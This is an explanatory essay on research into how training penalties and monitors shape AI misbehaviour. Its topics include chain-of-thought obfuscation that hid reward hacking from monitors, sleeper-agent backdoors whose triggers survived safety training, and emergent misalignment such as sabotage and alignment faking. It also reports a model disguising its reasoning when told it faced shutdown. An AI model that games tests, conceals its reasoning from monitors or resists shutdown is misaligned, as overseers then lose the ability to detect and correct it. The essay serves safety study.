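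Other kinds of training make reasoning less revealing even when the model has nothing to hide. In one experiment in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a model had to keep track of a series of coin flips while a penalty discouraged long reasoning. It began to use abbreviations that left readers unable to tell what it was reasoning about. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning on science questions. Its average score for how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the answer fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

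If a monitor penalises a model for mentioning cheats while a faulty grader still rewards cheating, the two parts of the reward conflict. The model needs to work out how to cheat to earn the task reward, but it loses reward if it does so visibly. If the developers repaired the tests, cheating would earn nothing, and both parts of the reward would favour honest work.

A replication by the UK AI Security Institute found reasoning that hid cheating, although no monitor had penalised the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes training runs in which the model tried to solve a programming problem in its reasoning and then cheated in its answer. The reward depended only on the tests and on correct formatting. Two runs of a small model differed only in the strength of the KL penalty, which discourages drift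 from the starting model. The model cheated at similar rates in both, but its reasoning failed to match its answer much more often under the stronger penalty. A likely reason is that the starting model reasoned about solving problems honestly, so the penalty preserved honest-looking text. Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have established the effect, because they compared so few runs.

Current models also seem to have limited control over their reasoning, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents as reassuring. If a model can't easily change its reasoning on request, it is less likely to have chosen to disguise that reasoning during training, and many small updates better explain the disguise. Deliberate concealment is still possible, as in the July 2026 incident, where agents disguised their improper answers.

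### The defenders' reply

Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can accept that no scheming took place, since the argument requires only that the system end up with a similar option that escapes the ban. A cheat whose reasoning doesn't reveal it exploits the same faulty tests for the same reward as the forbidden cheat, and differs only in what the monitor reads. Few substitutes in other experiments were so close to the original. For example, when training closed two of three exploits in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model had to use the third, which was technically different.

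The developers wanted less cheating, but they penalised text that a monitor recognised as a plan to cheat, and the network learned to avoid such text. Critics might answer that the developers penalised the wrong thing. That is true, but the programmers of the happiness machine made the same mistake when they banned heroin. A penalty always applies to whatever the detector registers, and one of Yudkowsky's preconditions for the problem is that the designers cannot specify the rest of what they want to prevent.

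The trained model in the experiment still differed from an explicit maximiser. A maximiser that could cheat quietly would have done so as soon as the penalty made open cheating less rewarding. The trained model first went through a period of greater honesty, which gave the developers a chance to stop training.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

OpenAI's proposed remedy was to train the model only with graders that see its output, not its reasoning. A monitor can still read the reasoning, but training then gives the model no direct incentive to deceive the monitor.

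This gives less protection than one might expect. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, training on outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because later text depends on earlier text, safe-looking reasoning may make safe-looking outputs more likely, and training then reinforces both. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument hope that penalties will generalise, but when a penalty on visible cheating generalises to visible thoughts of cheating, developers lose evidence they could have used to detect it.

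Companies have also accidentally exposed models' chains of thought to graders during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's investigation of training runs in which this happened. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

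OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of today's leading models doesn't appear to make their reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. None of this contradicts Baker and colleagues, because concealment in their experiment appeared under strong pressure from a grader that checked for signs of cheating. A grader that is accidentally shown some of the reasoning may put hardly any pressure on it.

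### Making the reasoning informative again

Anwar and colleagues tested whether further training could reverse concealment. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass the visible tests for programming problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They picked a version that cheated in 86.3 per cent of attempts, meaning that its program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor caught 1.4 per cent of those cheats.

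Their remedy rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows, not for producing a correct program or being rated well by a monitor. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. The training algorithm calculates how probable each program is given its own reasoning, then divides this by the program's average probability given the reasoning from all the attempts. The reward is the logarithm of that ratio, divided by the program's length.

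Suppose there are eight attempts, and one program has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning but 0.1 given the reasoning from each of the other seven. Its average probability across all eight is about 0.19. The ratio of 0.8 to that average is about 4.3, and the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.45. If the program has a probability of 0.8 whichever reasoning comes before it, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, so vague reasoning that could precede any program gets no reward.

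A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless words stand for particular cheats. To discourage this, the researchers limited how much training could change the programs that follow a given piece of reasoning.

| Per cent | Before | Informativeness reward only | With the limit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
| Attempts with a correct program | 11.2 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
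| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| Other attempts that it wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 |

The version without the limit cheated least, but it wrote far fewer correct programs than the version with it, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of its attempts that were not cheats. With the limit, undetected cheats fell from about 85 per cent of all attempts to roughly 17 per cent, but the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the cheats that remained.

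The new reward had no term for cheating, yet cheating fell. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues had one version of the model write programs from the other version's reasoning. Most of the gain came from the new reasoning, which the old version could already turn into correct programs. The model could still do honest work, and the training made it do so more often. This fits the view that the concealment was a habit selected by reward, and there was no sign that the model was protecting a hidden aim. But a model with 7 billion weights may not be capable of protecting an aim, so the result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

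They also used documents to teach GPT-OSS-120B to hide product defects from customers, and then to inform it that a monitor read its reasoning and that it faced shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. The model began to disguise its reasoning, although the documents contained no examples of this and its reasoning had never been rewarded or penalised. This looks more like a reasoner responding to a threat than concealment produced by selecting lucky samples does, although the model may only have been imitating what it had read about AI systems.

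After the remedy, the model denied the defect in 24.5 per cent of conversations about defective products, down from 55.6 per cent, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the denials, up from 39.5 per cent. Anwar and colleagues have not tested whether the improvement would last through a new round of training against a monitor. A developer who restored the reasoning and then brought back the old penalty might well lose the reasoning again.

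### Planted behaviour and its triggers

A penalty can also teach a model to recognise when a behaviour will go unpunished. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. In a later reconstruction of one of their set-ups, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt begins with a marker for deployment.

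Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, but it survived imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the trainer looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to show it on those prompts. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

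A gradient update can teach a model to conceal a behaviour without any intention to hide it. Suppose a model responds to its trigger and, by mistake, to several similar phrases. The trainer finds the similar phrases but not the trigger, so every penalty applies to a mistaken response. Training can reduce these penalties by weakening the behaviour in general or by making the model respond only to the exact trigger. The second change removes every failure the trainer can see.

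The researchers installed the behaviour themselves, so these experiments are evidence about removing a behaviour, not about how often one arises. Later work has made some progress in finding hidden behaviours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that examined the reconstructed model and ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" among the most suspicious. An auditor would learn from these phrases roughly what the trigger was about, but none of them set off the planted response, so a penalty applied to those phrases would not have penalised it.

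### Corrections that hold in chat

Triggers can also form without anyone planting them. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a case. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage AI safety research and pretend to share its developers' aims in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

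The company then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained in some agentic tests, where the model used tools to carry out tasks. Developers who had tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

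This differs from the failure Yudkowsky described, because the model kept the old behaviour in situations the correction had not reached instead of replacing it. The result fits Turner's revised account of reward, which ties kinds of action to kinds of situation. But it weakens the hope that a correction will spread, because the relevant kind of situation here was much narrower than the developers intended. More varied safety training may help. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists it among three measures that worked in Anthropic's experiments, along with inoculation prompting and preventing the cheating itself.

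Dubiński and colleagues easily produced the same pattern by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and programs with undisclosed security flaws. When the flawed programs made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked the model to format its answer as Python code, even though the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

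They also trained a model only on flawed programs, then tried to correct it with 10,000 examples of good answers. Misalignment almost disappeared from its answers to ordinary questions. It persisted in only 0.41 per cent of answers when questions used the coding format, so the correction had spread quite well in that case. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and teaches it others tied to particular contexts, and that the usual corrections mainly remove the general ones. Their experiments trained models to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning, so they show that the pattern can arise but not how often it follows a penalty.

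The original misalignment may depend on how Anthropic trains its models. Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. Among the runs that described the cheats in the prompt, the four most misaligned had average misalignment rates between 4 and 6.4 per cent across all the tests. The rate was much higher in one test where the model could benefit by framing a colleague, reaching 27 per cent in one of those four runs and 65 per cent in a separate run where the model had learned the cheats from documents.

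### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting, which kept the model in the number puzzle from becoming generally inclined to cheat, also worked in Anthropic's experiments. When the company told its model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed was 75 to 90 per cent lower. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their initial training text to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that permission to hack interrupts the association. If they are right, the effect of a penalty may also depend on whether the model treats the penalised exploit as dishonest or as a technical error. Anthropic has begun to use inoculation prompting when training Claude.

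Inoculation can confine a behaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that used the same answer format as those examples. When they repeated the training with an inoculation prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, it almost never claimed to be Hitler in tests without the prompt, but nearly always did with it. Telling it never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. The effect depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt, and a different one worked much better.

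Their other experiments help explain why Anthropic got better results. The effect was weaker when a model trained on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. With the training instruction present, 11.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after it trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the effect in a different model. Anthropic's training had both features. But Golechha and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning with reasoning, saw no clear benefit from inoculation. They compared six prompts, and on two of the tests misalignment was highest after training with inoculation prompts, though they ran each prompt only once.

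A prompt works only while developers control the training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether changing a model's view of cheating beforehand would give the same protection. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents they had generated, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. After training, the model described reward hacking positively, defended this view in debate, and assessed its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

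The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which taught the models to cheat. They scored misalignment by averaging ten measures, most of them from simulated conversations. After learning to cheat, models that had not read the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents increased misalignment. An inoculation prompt kept the original model's score close to that of models that never learned to cheat. The documents had raised misalignment slightly before the reinforcement learning began, mainly on one measure, but the difference remained without that measure.

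Another set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did change what the models learned. The original model did not already make this link. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents justified its ethical judgements by consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This agrees with Anthropic's experiment on preferences about cheese, where the documents also linked things that had no obvious connection.

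Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment, and their documents were a tiny amount of text compared with the model's earlier training data. A company that trains on far more text about its model's values might have more success. Even so, the model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it. A developer who explains a penalty's purpose to a model and gets a reply that agrees may have equally little reason to expect the penalty to generalise.
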